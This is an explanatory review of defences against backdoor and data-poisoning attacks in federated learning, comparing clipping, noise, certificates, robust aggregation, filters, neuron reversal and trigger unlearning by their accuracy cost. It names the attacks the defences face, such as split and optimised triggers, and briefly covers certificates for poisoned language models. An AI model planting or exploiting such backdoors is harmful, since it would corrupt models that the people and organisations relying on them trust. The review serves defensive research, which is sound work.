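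1. It compares the directions of the clients' models and looks for a cluster that contains more than half of them. It rejects every model outside that cluster.
2. It finds the median length $S$ of all the updates, including the rejected ones, and clips the remaining updates to $S$.
3. It averages them with equal weights and adds noise with standard deviation $\lambda S$ to every parameter.

If the clipping bound is the median update length and most clients are honest, an attacker can't push the bound above the length of the longest honest update. The bound also shrinks as honest updates shrink during training. On network traffic from household devices, a fixed bound of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy to 0%. A fixed bound of 10 let the attack succeed completely once at least 35% of the attackers' training data was poisoned. The median avoided both failures. Even when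 nobody attacks, though, it clips nearly half of the updates, because they are longer than the median. For example, if five honest clients send updates of length 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 4, the last two are clipped to 1.5.

The argument for needing less noise starts from a linear model, whose output is the length of the weight vector times the length of the input vector times the cosine of the angle between them. A poisoned model changes the output most if its weight vector is unusually long or points in an unusual direction, and hiding a larger change takes more noise. The paper proves this only for linear models and relies on experiments for neural networks.

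In one experiment on the device traffic, 40 of the 100 clients were malicious. Noise alone needed a standard deviation of 0.10 to bring attack success to zero, and main-task accuracy was then 54.2%. After filtering and clipping, a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough, and accuracy was 100%. This supports the claim that filtering and clipping reduce the noise needed tenfold, but 0.01 was the smallest amount tested, so some or all of that noise may have been unnecessary. A second experiment gives better evidence that filtering alone is not enough. When 80 malicious clients out of 200 varied their share of poisoned data to blend in, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against the filter alone and 0% against the full method.

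In the attack shown in this table, the attacker trains the malicious model to stay close to honest clients' models. Each cell lists main-task accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Setting | Reddit word prediction | CIFAR-10 | Device traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 22.7% / – | 92.2% / – | 100.0% / – |
| FedAvg, attacked | 22.6% / 100% | 89.8% / 81.9% | 100.0% / 100% |
| Clipping and noise, attacked | 18.9% / 14.0% | 78.9% / 0% | 82.3% / 14.8% |
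| FLAME, attacked | 22.3% / 0% | 91.9% / 0% | 99.8% / 0% |

Compared with FedAvg without an attack, FLAME lost at most 0.4 points of accuracy, while ordinary clipping and noise lost 3.8 to 17.7 points. FLAME lost more under other attacks on CIFAR-10, although Nguyen and colleagues describe its effect on accuracy as negligible. Accuracy was 84.3% with FedAvg and 79.3% with FLAME under an edge-case attack, and 68.8% and 65.1% under an attack that limits how far the malicious model can move. Comparisons made under attack normally make a defence look better than it is, so losses of 5.0 and 3.7 points are a warning sign. In a test of training speed without an attack, FLAME needed an average of 1.67 extra rounds, and at most four, to come within 1% of the undefended accuracy.

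The filter also rejected many honest clients. Nguyen and colleagues report that only 22.2% of the rejected models were malicious on Reddit, 23.8% on CIFAR-10 and 59.5% on device traffic. Average accuracy hardly fell, presumably because the remaining clients had similar data. When each CIFAR-10 client held only one class, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 91.0%, but this test began with an almost fully trained model, which limits how much a filter can reduce accuracy.

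Even the reduced noise is several times as long as the median update. The paper sets $\lambda$ to 0.001 for images, which makes the noise 3.3 times as long as the median update in its 11-million-parameter model. For device traffic, with 507,000 parameters and $\lambda = 0.01$, the noise is about 7 times as long.

The noise also fails to give the privacy guarantee that the theory relies on. The paper calls a model with enough differential privacy "backdoor-free", but its values of $\varepsilon$ run from 395 to 4,191. Even at 395, the definition allows one client to multiply the probability of an outcome by more than $10^{171}$, so the guarantee puts no practical limit on that client's influence. FLAME's protection therefore has to be judged by its test results.

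A later variant, in *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025), clips more severely, shrinking any update longer than the median to the length of the shortest update in the round. Of the five honest clients above, the last two would have their updates cut to length 1, which is shorter than the median update. By this formula, a single client that sends a near-zero update could shrink nearly half of the other updates to almost nothing.

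### Certificates from noisy copies

Attackers can adapt to a defence that has only passed tests, as they did to clipping with the rare-word attack. A robustness certificate proves that no attack within stated limits could have changed a particular prediction.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *CRFL*, built a certificate from clipping and noise. After each round, the server clips the parameters of the whole shared model, rather than the individual updates, and adds noise. Once training ends, it makes 1,000 noisy copies of the model, and every prediction is a majority vote among them. Let $p_A$ be a lower bound on the winning class's share of the vote and $p_B$ an upper bound on the runner-up's. The prediction is the same as it would have been without the attack, provided the attackers changed their training examples by less than

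$$r = \frac{\sigma}{K}\sqrt{-\ln\left(1 - \left(\sqrt{p_A} - \sqrt{p_B}\right)^2\right)}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the training noise in the round of the attack. $K$ grows with the number of attackers, the share of examples they poison and how much they enlarge their updates, and it shrinks as later honest training dilutes the attack.

In the formula, a larger $\sigma$ increases the radius and a closer vote shrinks it. Adding noise raises $\sigma$, but it also makes the model less accurate and can split the vote. With $\sigma$ and $K$ fixed, a vote of 0.7 to 0.1 gives a radius about 7.5 times as large as a vote of 0.5 to 0.4. In experiments on digits, letters and loan records, more training noise allowed larger changes to be certified but lowered accuracy, while the final vote reduced accuracy only slightly. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) raised the noise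 until the radius covered the trigger of a stronger attack, which stopped the attack at a "huge sacrifice on accuracy".

A certificate also says nothing about whether the prediction is right. The classifier that labels every picture "frog" could have a certificate for all of its answers. Papers therefore report both the certified rate, the share of predictions with a certificate, and certified accuracy, the share that are certified and correct. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) shows how far the two can diverge:

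| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified rate | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRFL | 70.2% | 93.4% | 67.5% |
| "Perturbing" variant | 56.1% | 99.4% | 56.2% |
| The paper's own method | 73.4% | 99.8% | 73.1% |

The variant in the second row certified more predictions than CRFL, but its accuracy was 14 points lower. The paper's own method did better on all three measures, so a higher certified rate doesn't always mean lower accuracy.

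CRFL's proof assumes that all attackers act together in a single round and that the loss is convex, which rules out ordinary neural networks. Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression. The constant they used covers only changes to an example's features with the label held fixed, but a typical backdoor attack changes the label too.

### Certificates from voting

Another kind of certificate holds for a limited number of malicious clients, whatever they do. In *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*, Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) trained many shared models, each on a random subset of the clients, and took a majority vote. With 20 malicious clients out of 1,000, certified accuracy on MNIST was 88%.

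*FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a version of the method that divides the clients into separate groups, so each malicious client can corrupt only one group's model. If 350 of 500 models vote for "3" and 119 for "8", the lead is 231 votes. Each corrupted model can narrow that lead by two, so 115 malicious clients could not change the answer, whatever attack they used.

FLCert's certified accuracy on MNIST was 81% with 100 malicious clients out of 1,000 and evenly distributed data, and at most 74% when the data was more uneven. Undefended FedAvg and CRFL were more accurate than FLCert when there was no attack, but their certified accuracy was zero with just one malicious client. CRFL's certificate fails here because an attacker need not limit the size of the changes to its own data.

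Using more groups lets the defence tolerate more attackers, but it weakens each model because fewer clients train it. With 1,000 clients in 500 groups, for example, only two clients train each model. Cao and colleagues found that adding groups lowered the accuracy of the vote even without an attack. Knowledge that few clients hold is especially likely to be lost. If the ten hospitals formed five pairs, the two with cases of the rare disease could train at most two of the five models to recognise it, so the vote would normally miss the disease. Every prediction also requires running all the models.

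### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

A backdoor attacker changes both the training data and the test input that carries the trigger, and recent certificates cover both changes together. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) adds noise to test inputs and combines this with either private training or a vote among models trained on separate parts of the data. It certifies predictions on MNIST and CIFAR-10. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) sets separate limits on the number of poisoned examples, the change to their features, the change to their labels and the change to the test input. It then trains on random samples of the data, with noise added to features and labels, to produce a certificate for any combination of these limits.

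For language models, *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) adds noise to the parameters. Its theorem assumes that, on a clean input, the noisy model gives the same answer as an unpoisoned model without noise. The proof therefore assumes no loss of accuracy, and only experiments can measure the actual loss.

All three certificates are for models trained in one place. They are difficult to apply to federated learning because the two from 2026 cover only a limited number of poisoned training examples, while a malicious client can poison every example it holds. If ten hospitals hold 1,000 scans each, a certificate against one dishonest hospital would have to tolerate 1,000 poisoned scans out of 10,000.

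## What do robust averaging and client filtering cost?

A server can also limit dishonest clients without adding noise, by changing how it combines clients' updates. Some rules work on each parameter separately, while others reject whole clients or give them less weight. Every rule discards some of what honest clients send. The loss of accuracy depends on the rule, its settings and how much the honest clients' data differ. For the robust learning rate, estimates of this loss on CIFAR-10 alone range from zero to more than 27 points.

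### Median, trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum

Suppose five honest clients send the values 1, 2, 3, 5 and 10 for the same parameter. The client that sends 10 has unusual data. FedAvg with equal weights would move the parameter by the mean, 4.2. Four robust rules give smaller values:

- The median is the middle value, 3. It would still be 3 if the last client had sent 6 or 1,000, so the size of that client's correction has no effect.
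- A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end averages 2, 3 and 5, which gives 3.33.
- Krum keeps the update that lies closest to its neighbours, which here is 2.
- Multi-Krum averages several of the updates that Krum ranks highest. If it keeps four, the result is 2.75.

To withstand $m$ dishonest clients out of $N$, Krum gives client $i$ the score

$$s_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2$$

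where $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains the $N-m-2$ clients whose updates are nearest to client $i$'s. The lowest score wins. With $m = 1$, the server compares each of the five clients with its two nearest neighbours, and the scores are 5, 2, 5, 13 and 74. In a real model Krum measures distances between whole updates, so it accepts or discards everything a client sent. The median can take each parameter from a different client.

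All four results are below the mean because one honest value is far above the rest. If the clients had sent 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean, the median and the trimmed mean would all be 3. The median and trimmed mean therefore reduce accuracy only slightly when honest updates are spread evenly around their average, and more when only a few clients have examples of a class. Krum discards most of the updates in either case.

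Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, tested the median under attack. With Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, divided evenly among clients, accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 93.5% for FedAvg without an attack. On digits that each client had written by hand, accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 98.6%. The median gave little protection, because the backdoor still succeeded 100% of the time on Fashion-MNIST and 82.3% of the time on the digits. Clipping and strong noise reduced attack success on Fashion-MNIST to 10.5%, but accuracy fell to 85.8%.

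Krum's accuracy loss depends heavily on how many updates the server keeps. *Survey on Federated Learning Threats* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues, 2022) compared three settings with one attacker among 30 clients. The attacker used wrong labels to damage the whole model, so these figures don't measure protection against backdoors. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, each client held only some of the classes.

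| Rule | Handwritten digits | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 96.5% | 87.1% | 83.5% |
| Krum | 89.1% | 72.6% | 74.7% |
| Multi-Krum, keeping 5 | 91.3% | 84.0% | 81.6% |
| Multi-Krum, keeping 20 | 95.6% | 87.2% | 84.3% |

Krum lost between 7.4 and 14.5 points of accuracy, whereas Multi-Krum lost at most 0.9 when it kept 20 updates. But keeping more updates makes it more likely that an attacker's update is among them. Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues, in *Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection*, tested Multi-Krum on CIFAR-10 with one attacker among ten clients. Accuracy was 79.5% with and without the defence, but attack success rose from 91.0% to 99.8% with it. A filter that keeps the attacker and rejects honest clients can strengthen a backdoor, because fewer honest updates remain to dilute it. With 40 clients and a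 trigger split among four attackers, Multi-Krum reduced attack success from 66.0% to 4.9% and lost only 1.7 points of accuracy.

### FoolsGold

FoolsGold rejects similarity instead of difference. It assumes that attackers share a goal and will therefore send similar updates, while honest clients have varied data. In each round the server works through these steps:

1. It adds up all the updates that each client has sent so far.
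2. It computes the cosine similarity of every pair of totals, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. It gives each client a weight between 0 and 1. The more closely a client resembles another one, the lower its weight. Two clients that send identical updates both get 0.

Reducing the weight of clients that resemble each other discards information from honest clients with similar data, such as two branches of the same hospital group. The two hospitals with cases of the rare disease could also lose weight, since they resemble each other more than they resemble the rest. The method can also miss a lone attacker, because no other client resembles it.

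If all the honest clients have similar data, FoolsGold can't separate them from the attackers. Ozdayi and colleagues found that it then gave all clients nearly the same weight. On Fashion-MNIST the result was close to undefended FedAvg, with 93.1% accuracy and 100% attack success. *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) reports that FoolsGold lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.2 points with no attacker, and that attack success averaged 76% in the tests with attackers. The accuracy loss can be much larger, as in an attack-free test by Dao and colleagues where FoolsGold reached only 10.2% accuracy.

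### FLTrust and its trusted data

FLTrust gives the server a reference of its own. The server trains on a small, clean data set in every round, which produces an update $\Delta_0$. It then gives each client a trust score $c_k$, scales every client's update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and takes a weighted average:

$$c_k = \max\left(0,\ \cos(\Delta_k, \Delta_0)\right), \qquad \Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_k c_k}\sum_k c_k\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_k\|}\,\Delta_k$$

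An update at a right angle to the server's, or pointing away from it, gets zero weight. Scaling also removes any information in the length of an honest update.

In the ten-hospital example, the model has one parameter for common diagnoses and one for the rare disease. Eight hospitals send (1, 0), and the two with cases of the disease send (1, 1). If the server's data include no cases, its own update is (1, 0). The two hospitals then each get a trust score of 0.71, and the disease parameter moves by 0.11, compared with 0.2 under FedAvg. The model learns the disease about half as fast, but under the median it would not learn the disease at all. However, two attackers who sent (1, 1) would get the same partial trust.

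On CIFAR-10, Obioma and colleagues measured an accuracy loss of only 0.4 points with no attacker. Attack success averaged 11.0% over six attacks. When all ten clients took part in every round, accuracy under attack was about 3 points lower than with undefended FedAvg, for both evenly mixed and non-IID data.

The trusted data are hard to get. Wilkerson and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that the server has clean, representative examples, especially when clients' data differ. Dao and colleagues object that the assumption conflicts with the privacy that federated learning is meant to provide. A consortium of hospitals might assemble a few hundred scans with patients' consent, but a small sample can easily miss the rare cases that need protecting. Trusted data that differ from the training data can also reduce accuracy. Obioma and colleagues' own defence, which also needs trusted images,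 lost about 3 points of accuracy when those images came from CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10.

### How the robust learning rate works

With the robust learning rate, the server counts how many client updates would increase each parameter and how many would decrease it. If the two counts are too close, the server moves the parameter in the opposite direction to the average update. The method needs no trusted data and does not identify attackers.

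The learning rate $\eta$ sets how far the server moves the model along the average update. In the rule that Ozdayi and colleagues proposed, the learning rate for parameter $i$ is

$$\eta_i = \begin{cases} \eta & \text{if } \left|\sum_k \mathrm{sgn}(\Delta_{k,i})\right| \ge \theta \\ -\eta & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where sgn is +1 for a positive value, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero, and $\theta$ is a threshold that the operator chooses.

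Suppose there are ten clients and the threshold is 4. Six clients send +0.1 and four send −0.05. The average is +0.04, but the signs sum to 2, which is below the threshold, so the server reverses the update and moves the parameter by −0.04. This can happen even if all ten clients are honest. If a seventh client had sent a positive update, the signs would have summed to 4 and the server would have followed the average.

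The median leaves the rare disease's parameter unchanged, but the robust learning rate makes the model worse at recognising the disease. The signs from the ten hospitals again sum to 2, so the robust learning rate moves the parameter by −0.2.

The reversal is meant to move the model away from the backdoor when attackers pull the average their way but the vote stays below the threshold. Ozdayi and colleagues assume that honest and malicious updates point in different directions for at least some parameters. The threshold must be higher than the number of dishonest clients, who could otherwise reach it by themselves, but low enough for the honest clients to reach.

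### Results for the robust learning rate

Ozdayi and colleagues describe the effect on accuracy as minimal, but later tests showed much larger losses. The table gives main-task accuracy. An asterisk marks rows where the FedAvg figure also comes from a run under attack. Client counts are per round.

| Test | FedAvg | Robust learning rate | Loss in points | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozdayi and colleagues: Fashion-MNIST, 10 clients, θ = 4 | 93.5% | 92.9% | 0.6 | 0% |
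| Same authors: CIFAR-10, 40 clients, θ = 8 | 79.0% | 77.5% | 1.5 | 9.0% |
| Same authors: non-IID digits, about 33 clients, θ = 7 | 98.5% | 95.2% | 3.3 | 0% |
| Wilkerson and colleagues: Fashion-MNIST, 10 clients, θ = 4 | 93.4%* | 92.5% | 0.9 | 0% |
| Same authors: CIFAR-10, small network, 10 clients, θ = 4 | 79.5%* | 54.1% | 25.4 | 3.6% |
| Same authors: CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 network, 10 clients, θ = 4 | 85.1%* | 57.5% | 27.6 | 8.0% |
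| Same authors: CIFAR-10, small network, 40 clients, θ = 8, split trigger | 78.7%* | 71.8% | 6.9 | 8.5% |
| Obioma and colleagues: CIFAR-10, 10 of 100 clients, no attacker | 88.7% | 79.3% | 9.5 | – |
| Same authors: CIFAR-10, 10 clients, evenly mixed data | 88.4%* | 79.3% | 9.1 | 2.4% |
| Same authors: CIFAR-10, 10 clients, non-IID data | 85.7%* | 59.9% | 25.8 | 3.4% |
| Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues: CIFAR-10, pretrained network, non-IID data | 83.5% | 85.6% | −2.1 | 6.1% |

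Only the first test by Obioma and colleagues measures how much accuracy is lost to the defence alone, because neither the defended nor the undefended run had an attacker. The other tests' results also include some effect of the attack. That effect was probably small in the tests by Wilkerson and colleagues, because their baseline accuracy under attack, 79.5%, is close to the 79.0% that Ozdayi and colleagues measured on a similar network without an attack.

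Obioma and colleagues write in their text that the defence loses 17.42% of accuracy on CIFAR-10, but their own table doesn't support this. It shows a loss of 9.5 points without an attacker and an average of 11.1 under six attacks. (The same 79.26% also appears for two different federations with evenly mixed data, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.)

### Why the losses differ so much

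A threshold is stricter when it is large relative to the number of clients. With ten clients and a threshold of 4, at least seven (70%) must agree, compared with 24 (60%) for 40 clients and a threshold of 8. Suppose each honest client's update independently has a 65% chance of increasing a parameter. The server would then reverse that parameter's step in 46% of rounds with ten clients and 20% with 40. This may partly explain why Wilkerson and colleagues measured a loss of 25.4 points with ten clients and 6.9 with 40, although the attack also differed between the two tests.

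Protecting against more attackers requires a higher threshold, which lowers accuracy further. Ozdayi and colleagues raised the threshold from 12 to 16 and then 20 as the share of attackers among 40 clients grew from 20% to 30% and 40%. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was 3.3, 6.3 and 10.2 points below that of FedAvg under the same attacks, and the backdoor never succeeded. When Wilkerson and colleagues instead kept the threshold at 7 on the non-IID digits and raised the share of attackers from 10% to 30%, attack success rose from 0.16% to 99.89%.

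The dataset affects the accuracy loss at least as much as the threshold does. With ten clients and a threshold of 4, accuracy fell by 0.9 points on Fashion-MNIST and by more than 25 on CIFAR-10. This is probably because honest clients' updates agree less often on a harder task, so the server reverses more useful steps. On CIFAR-100, Obioma and colleagues measured a loss of 18.5 points under attack, close to the 20 points that Xu and colleagues found without an attack.

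Clients' updates disagree even more when their data are unevenly distributed (non-IID). In the two ten-client tests by Obioma and colleagues, the accuracy loss rose from 9.1 points with evenly mixed data to 25.8 with non-IID data. Ozdayi and colleagues had noted that differences in local data can pull updates in different directions even without an attack, but left the effect on accuracy for future work.

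In tests by Wilkerson and colleagues, the larger ResNet-9 lost slightly more accuracy than the small network. Starting from a trained model may reduce the loss a great deal. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues used a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so the clients had less training to do. They also combined the defence with clipping and a little noise. The negative loss in the table is weak evidence that the defence improved the model. The median and the trimmed mean beat the same baseline by almost as much, so the baseline may have been low.

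The robust learning rate also slows training, so Ozdayi and colleagues tried switching it on only when the model was nearly finished. On Fashion-MNIST, they activated it in round 41, when the attack success rate was 100%. By round 124 that rate had fallen to 0%, and final accuracy was 92.8%. On the non-IID digits, the usual threshold of 7 first reduced attack success from 99% to 2%, but it rose again to 45% by round 500. A threshold of 8 kept attack success at 1.4%, but accuracy fell from above 97% to 93.4%.

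Combining defences can reduce accuracy by more than the sum of their separate losses. On the same digits under attack, accuracy fell from the attack-free baseline of 98.5% by 1.8 points with tight clipping alone, 3.3 points with the robust learning rate alone, and 8.5 points with both.

With similar small networks, 40 clients and a threshold of 8, Ozdayi and colleagues measured a loss of 1.5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Wilkerson and colleagues measured a loss of 6.9. This difference is hard to explain. Wilkerson and colleagues used a split trigger and an attacked baseline, but neither is an obvious reason for a larger loss. The length of training isn't an obvious reason either, since they trained for longer (200 rounds rather than 100).

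### How false positives become lost accuracy

How much damage a filter does by excluding honest clients depends on whether it excludes the same ones every round. Suppose it wrongly rejects two of ten hospitals in each round. If it picks them at random, each hospital still takes part in about 80% of rounds, and the model eventually learns from all the data. The average update is noisier because it comes from fewer clients, but extra rounds can largely make up for that. If the filter rejects the same two hospitals every time, the model never learns from their data, however long training lasts.

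The false positive rate is 20% in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't predict the accuracy loss. When Dao and colleagues ran tests without attackers, FLAME excluded 39.3% of honest clients and still reached higher accuracy than a filter that excluded 7.7%.

Some filters exclude honest clients by design, because they give each client an anomaly score and reject every client whose score is above the average. Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira (2025) point out in *FL-CLEANER* that this rejects almost half of the clients even when nobody attacks. With non-IID data, the remaining clients may be unable to replace the information in the rejected clients' updates.

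FL-CLEANER looks for a gap in the scores instead. The server runs a few hundred of its own images through each client's model and records the activations, the numbers that the model's layers produce. A second network, trained to reconstruct normal activations, then gives each client an error score. The server accepts clients in order from the lowest score, stopping when the next score exceeds the previous one by more than 30% of the range between the lowest and highest scores.

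For example, six honest clients might have scores of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5. The average is 1.25, so the older method would reject three of them. Under the gap rule, the range is 0.5 and the largest permitted step is 0.15, so the server accepts all six. If an attacker with a score of 5 joins them, the permitted step becomes 1.2 and the server stops before reaching the attacker. The rule would also reject an honest client with a score of 3 if it were the only outlier, so it still relies on honest clients with unusual data getting fairly ordinary scores. In Ben Ghali and colleagues' tests without attackers, the rule excluded less than 1% of honest clients.

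They then compared three filters against two backdoor attacks. Thirty of 100 clients were malicious, the data were non-IID, and training under attack lasted 50 rounds. FLDetector filters clients by checking whether their updates are consistent over time. Each cell gives main-task accuracy, then attack success rate.

| Defence | MNIST, split trigger | MNIST, Neurotoxin | Fashion-MNIST, split trigger | Fashion-MNIST, Neurotoxin |
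|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% / 95.4% | 92.8% / 9.1% | 65.8% / 6.1% | 59.6% / 100% |
| FLAME | 9.8% / 0.0% | 16.8% / 0.0% | 42.1% / 9.1% | 54.1% / 23.4% |
| FLDetector | 85.7% / 11.9% | 93.9% / 9.6% | 75.0% / 16.3% | 71.4% / 43.9% |
| FL-CLEANER | 95.0% / 0.2% | 95.1% / 0.0% | 67.2% / 0.2% | 69.1% / 0.3% |

On MNIST, FLAME stopped both backdoors completely, but with the split trigger the model's accuracy was no better than guessing the digit at random. Ben Ghali and colleagues conclude that when the other filters stopped an attack, the model lost accuracy because they had blocked too many honest clients.

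That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other causes. Ben Ghali and colleagues report false positive rates for attacks that try to wreck the model, but not for these backdoor tests. FLAME also clips updates and adds noise, either of which could have caused part of the accuracy loss. Its accuracy here is also far below what Nguyen and colleagues reported for it on other tasks, so the settings may have been a poor fit for this federation.

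## Can a backdoor be removed while the useful parts of the model are kept?

Several defences from 2025 and 2026 come close to removing backdoors while keeping the useful parts of the model. In their developers' tests, they usually cut attack success to below 3% and keep main-task accuracy within about 5 points of undefended FedAvg. They use four approaches: repairing the finished model, training it to ignore triggers, excluding suspect clients more selectively, and deleting poisoned examples before training begins.

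Most of these tests compare two systems under attack, which can hide part of the accuracy loss caused by the defence. The developers also measured this loss with no attacker for only two of the five newest methods. It was 0.3 points for FeRA, a filter, and 0.6 to 0.9 points for ProtegoFed, which cleans the training data.

### Pruning quiet neurons

A backdoor often depends on neurons that respond to the trigger but barely activate on ordinary inputs. To prune a model, the defender runs clean examples through it, finds the neurons with the lowest average activation and deletes them. Fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean examples, can then restore some of the accuracy lost to pruning.

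Because the clients hold most of the clean examples in federated learning, Wu and colleagues had each client rank the neurons by their activation on its own data. The server then combined the rankings to decide which neurons to prune. According to *FLAIN* (Ding, Yang and Huang, 2025), the success of this method depends on the attacker's objectives, because deleting a neuron that serves both the backdoor and the main task harms both.

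Knowledge of rare cases could also be lost. In the ten-hospital example, a neuron that detects the rare disease would have low activation at eight hospitals, so its combined ranking would be similar to that of a backdoor neuron.

### FLAIN and its accuracy budget

FLAIN, the method that Ding and colleagues propose, reverses what a quiet neuron has learned instead of deleting the neuron. It acts on one layer near the end of the model. Let $w_0$ be a neuron's outgoing weights before training and $\Delta w$ their total change during training, so the finished weights are $w_0 + \Delta w$. For quiet neurons, FLAIN replaces them with

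$$w^* = w_0 - \Delta w$$

Suppose a weight started at 0.1 and ended at 0.5. Pruning would set it to 0, and FLAIN sets it to −0.3. If the neuron's activation is 0.01 on an ordinary image, its contribution to the next layer changes from 0.005 to −0.003, which hardly matters. If a trigger raises the activation to 10, the contribution changes from 5 to −3, so the neuron now works against the attacker's answer.

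The server decides how many neurons to reverse as follows:

1. It measures the model's accuracy and each neuron's average activation on a small, clean, held-out set.
2. It reverses the neurons whose activation is below a very low threshold.
3. It measures accuracy again. If the drop is smaller than a tolerance $\rho$, it raises the threshold and repeats step 2.
4. Once the drop reaches $\rho$, it stops and rescales the layer's weights to their original overall size.

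FLAIN lets the operator set the trade-off between accuracy and protection. The server can't measure attack success because it doesn't know the trigger, but it can measure accuracy on clean examples. FLAIN therefore reverses as many neurons as it can without exceeding the accuracy loss the operator allows. The hope is that these neurons include the ones that carry the backdoor.

FLAIN also lowers accuracy when the model has no backdoor, since its loop stops only when held-out accuracy has fallen by $\rho$. The loss on other data can be larger than $\rho$. Ding and colleagues set $\rho$ to 3.5 points or less and used 600 held-out images for CIFAR-10, so a drop of 3.5 points meant 21 more errors. On the test set, FLAIN lost up to 5.0 points. If the held-out set contains no cases of a rare disease, the neuron that detects it will appear inactive, and its loss won't show up in the accuracy check.

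In the main tests, four of ten clients were malicious and had poisoned 30% of their data. With evenly mixed CIFAR-10 data, FLAIN kept attack success to at most 0.3%, and its accuracy was 0.5, 1.1 and 2.6 points below FedAvg's under the same three attacks. These drops average 1.4 points, although the paper's text gives 0.6%. Pruning the same layer lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 4.2 points and left attack success between 14.5% and 84.1%. With non-IID data and a split trigger, FLAIN lost 1.7 to 4.8 points of accuracy, and attack success was just under 2%.

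FLAIN doesn't compare clients, so it doesn't need an honest majority. It kept attack success near zero even when half of the 20 clients were malicious. It also needs only the shared model, not individual updates, which should make it compatible with secure aggregation.

Ding and colleagues did not test FLAIN without an attacker or against an attacker who knew how it worked. The second omission matters because FLAIN relies on backdoor neurons activating only weakly on clean data. If a backdoor used neurons that ordinary images activate strongly, FLAIN would hit its limit on accuracy loss before reaching them.

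### Training the model to ignore triggers

Hardening leaves the backdoor's neurons in place and retrains the model to give the right answer despite the trigger. For example, if a sticker makes the model read a stop sign as "speed limit", honest clients train it on images of stop signs with that sticker, using the label "stop". This could also fix defended models that give neither the attacker's answer nor the right one.

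The clients don't know the real trigger, so they have to reconstruct one. In FLIP, a method from 2022, honest clients do this, then paste the reconstructed trigger onto their own images and train with the correct labels. *FedBAP* (Yan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a related method and tests FLIP alongside it.

In FedBAP, each client looks for the smallest patch that makes the model assign its images to a given class. A patch consists of a mask $M$, which sets where and how strongly it covers the image, and a pattern $p$. For each class $y$, the client minimises

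$$\ell\big(f((1-M)\,x + M\,p),\ y\big) + \lambda\,\|M\|$$

where $x$ is an image, $f$ is the model, and the loss $\ell$ is small when the model answers $y$. The second term penalises large masks. A backdoor acts as a shortcut to one class, so the patch for that class should be much smaller than the others.

The server averages the clients' best masks and keeps the pixels with a value of at least 0.5. Each client then designs a new pattern for that region, chosen to disturb the model's internal representation of the image as much as possible. In every later round, clients first make ten passes over their data with the pattern added but the labels kept correct, then the usual two passes over unaltered data. As the model learns to ignore the pattern, the server raises the weight of this extra training.

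The table shows results for non-IID CIFAR-10 data with 100 clients, ten of them malicious. Each cell gives main-task accuracy, then attack success averaged over the last 20 rounds. The critical-layer attack poisons only the layers that matter most to the backdoor.

| Method | Fixed pattern | Critical-layer attack | Optimised trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 85.8% / 97.9% | 75.0% / 91.3% | 86.2% / 100% |
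| FLIP | 86.0% / 4.4% | 74.7% / 8.6% | 85.8% / 100% |
| FedBAP | 90.0% / 1.6% | 78.6% / 2.3% | 89.3% / 2.4% |

FLIP reduced accuracy very little here, and by at most 2 points in the paper's other non-IID tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But it failed completely against the optimised trigger, which the attacker designs to survive unlearning. With evenly mixed data, it was also unreliable against the fixed pattern. Attack success averaged 10.3% over the last 20 rounds but peaked at 94.8%, so an operator who stopped training in the wrong round would have deployed a model with a working backdoor.

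FedBAP was 3.1 to 9.0 points more accurate than FedAvg in all nine non-IID tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Yan and colleagues attribute the gain to the added patches, which they say make the model more robust in general. The simpler explanation is that FedBAP clients trained more. From round 100 of 200, each FedBAP client made twelve passes over its data per round, compared with two for each FedAvg client.

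The paper's test of FedBAP's components at least partly supports this explanation. Without the adjustable weight, the attack succeeded 97.3% of the time, but FedBAP's accuracy was still 3.7 points above FedAvg's. Most of the gain therefore can't have come from removing the backdoor. A fairer baseline would be FedAvg with ten more passes per round over ordinary data.

On Fashion-MNIST, where the defence ran for only the last 15 or so of 100 rounds, FedBAP was 1.1 to 2.2 points less accurate than FedAvg. These differences may be a better guide to how much the defence reduces accuracy, although they were also measured under attack.

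FedBAP also needs the right setting for how fast the server raises the weight. With 40% malicious clients and an optimised trigger, the backdoor returned at settings below 3, and accuracy fell noticeably at 4. Yan and colleagues used 1 by default, 1.5 against the critical-layer attack and 3 against the optimised trigger when they varied the share of attackers. An operator would not know which attack to expect, and so could not match the setting to it.

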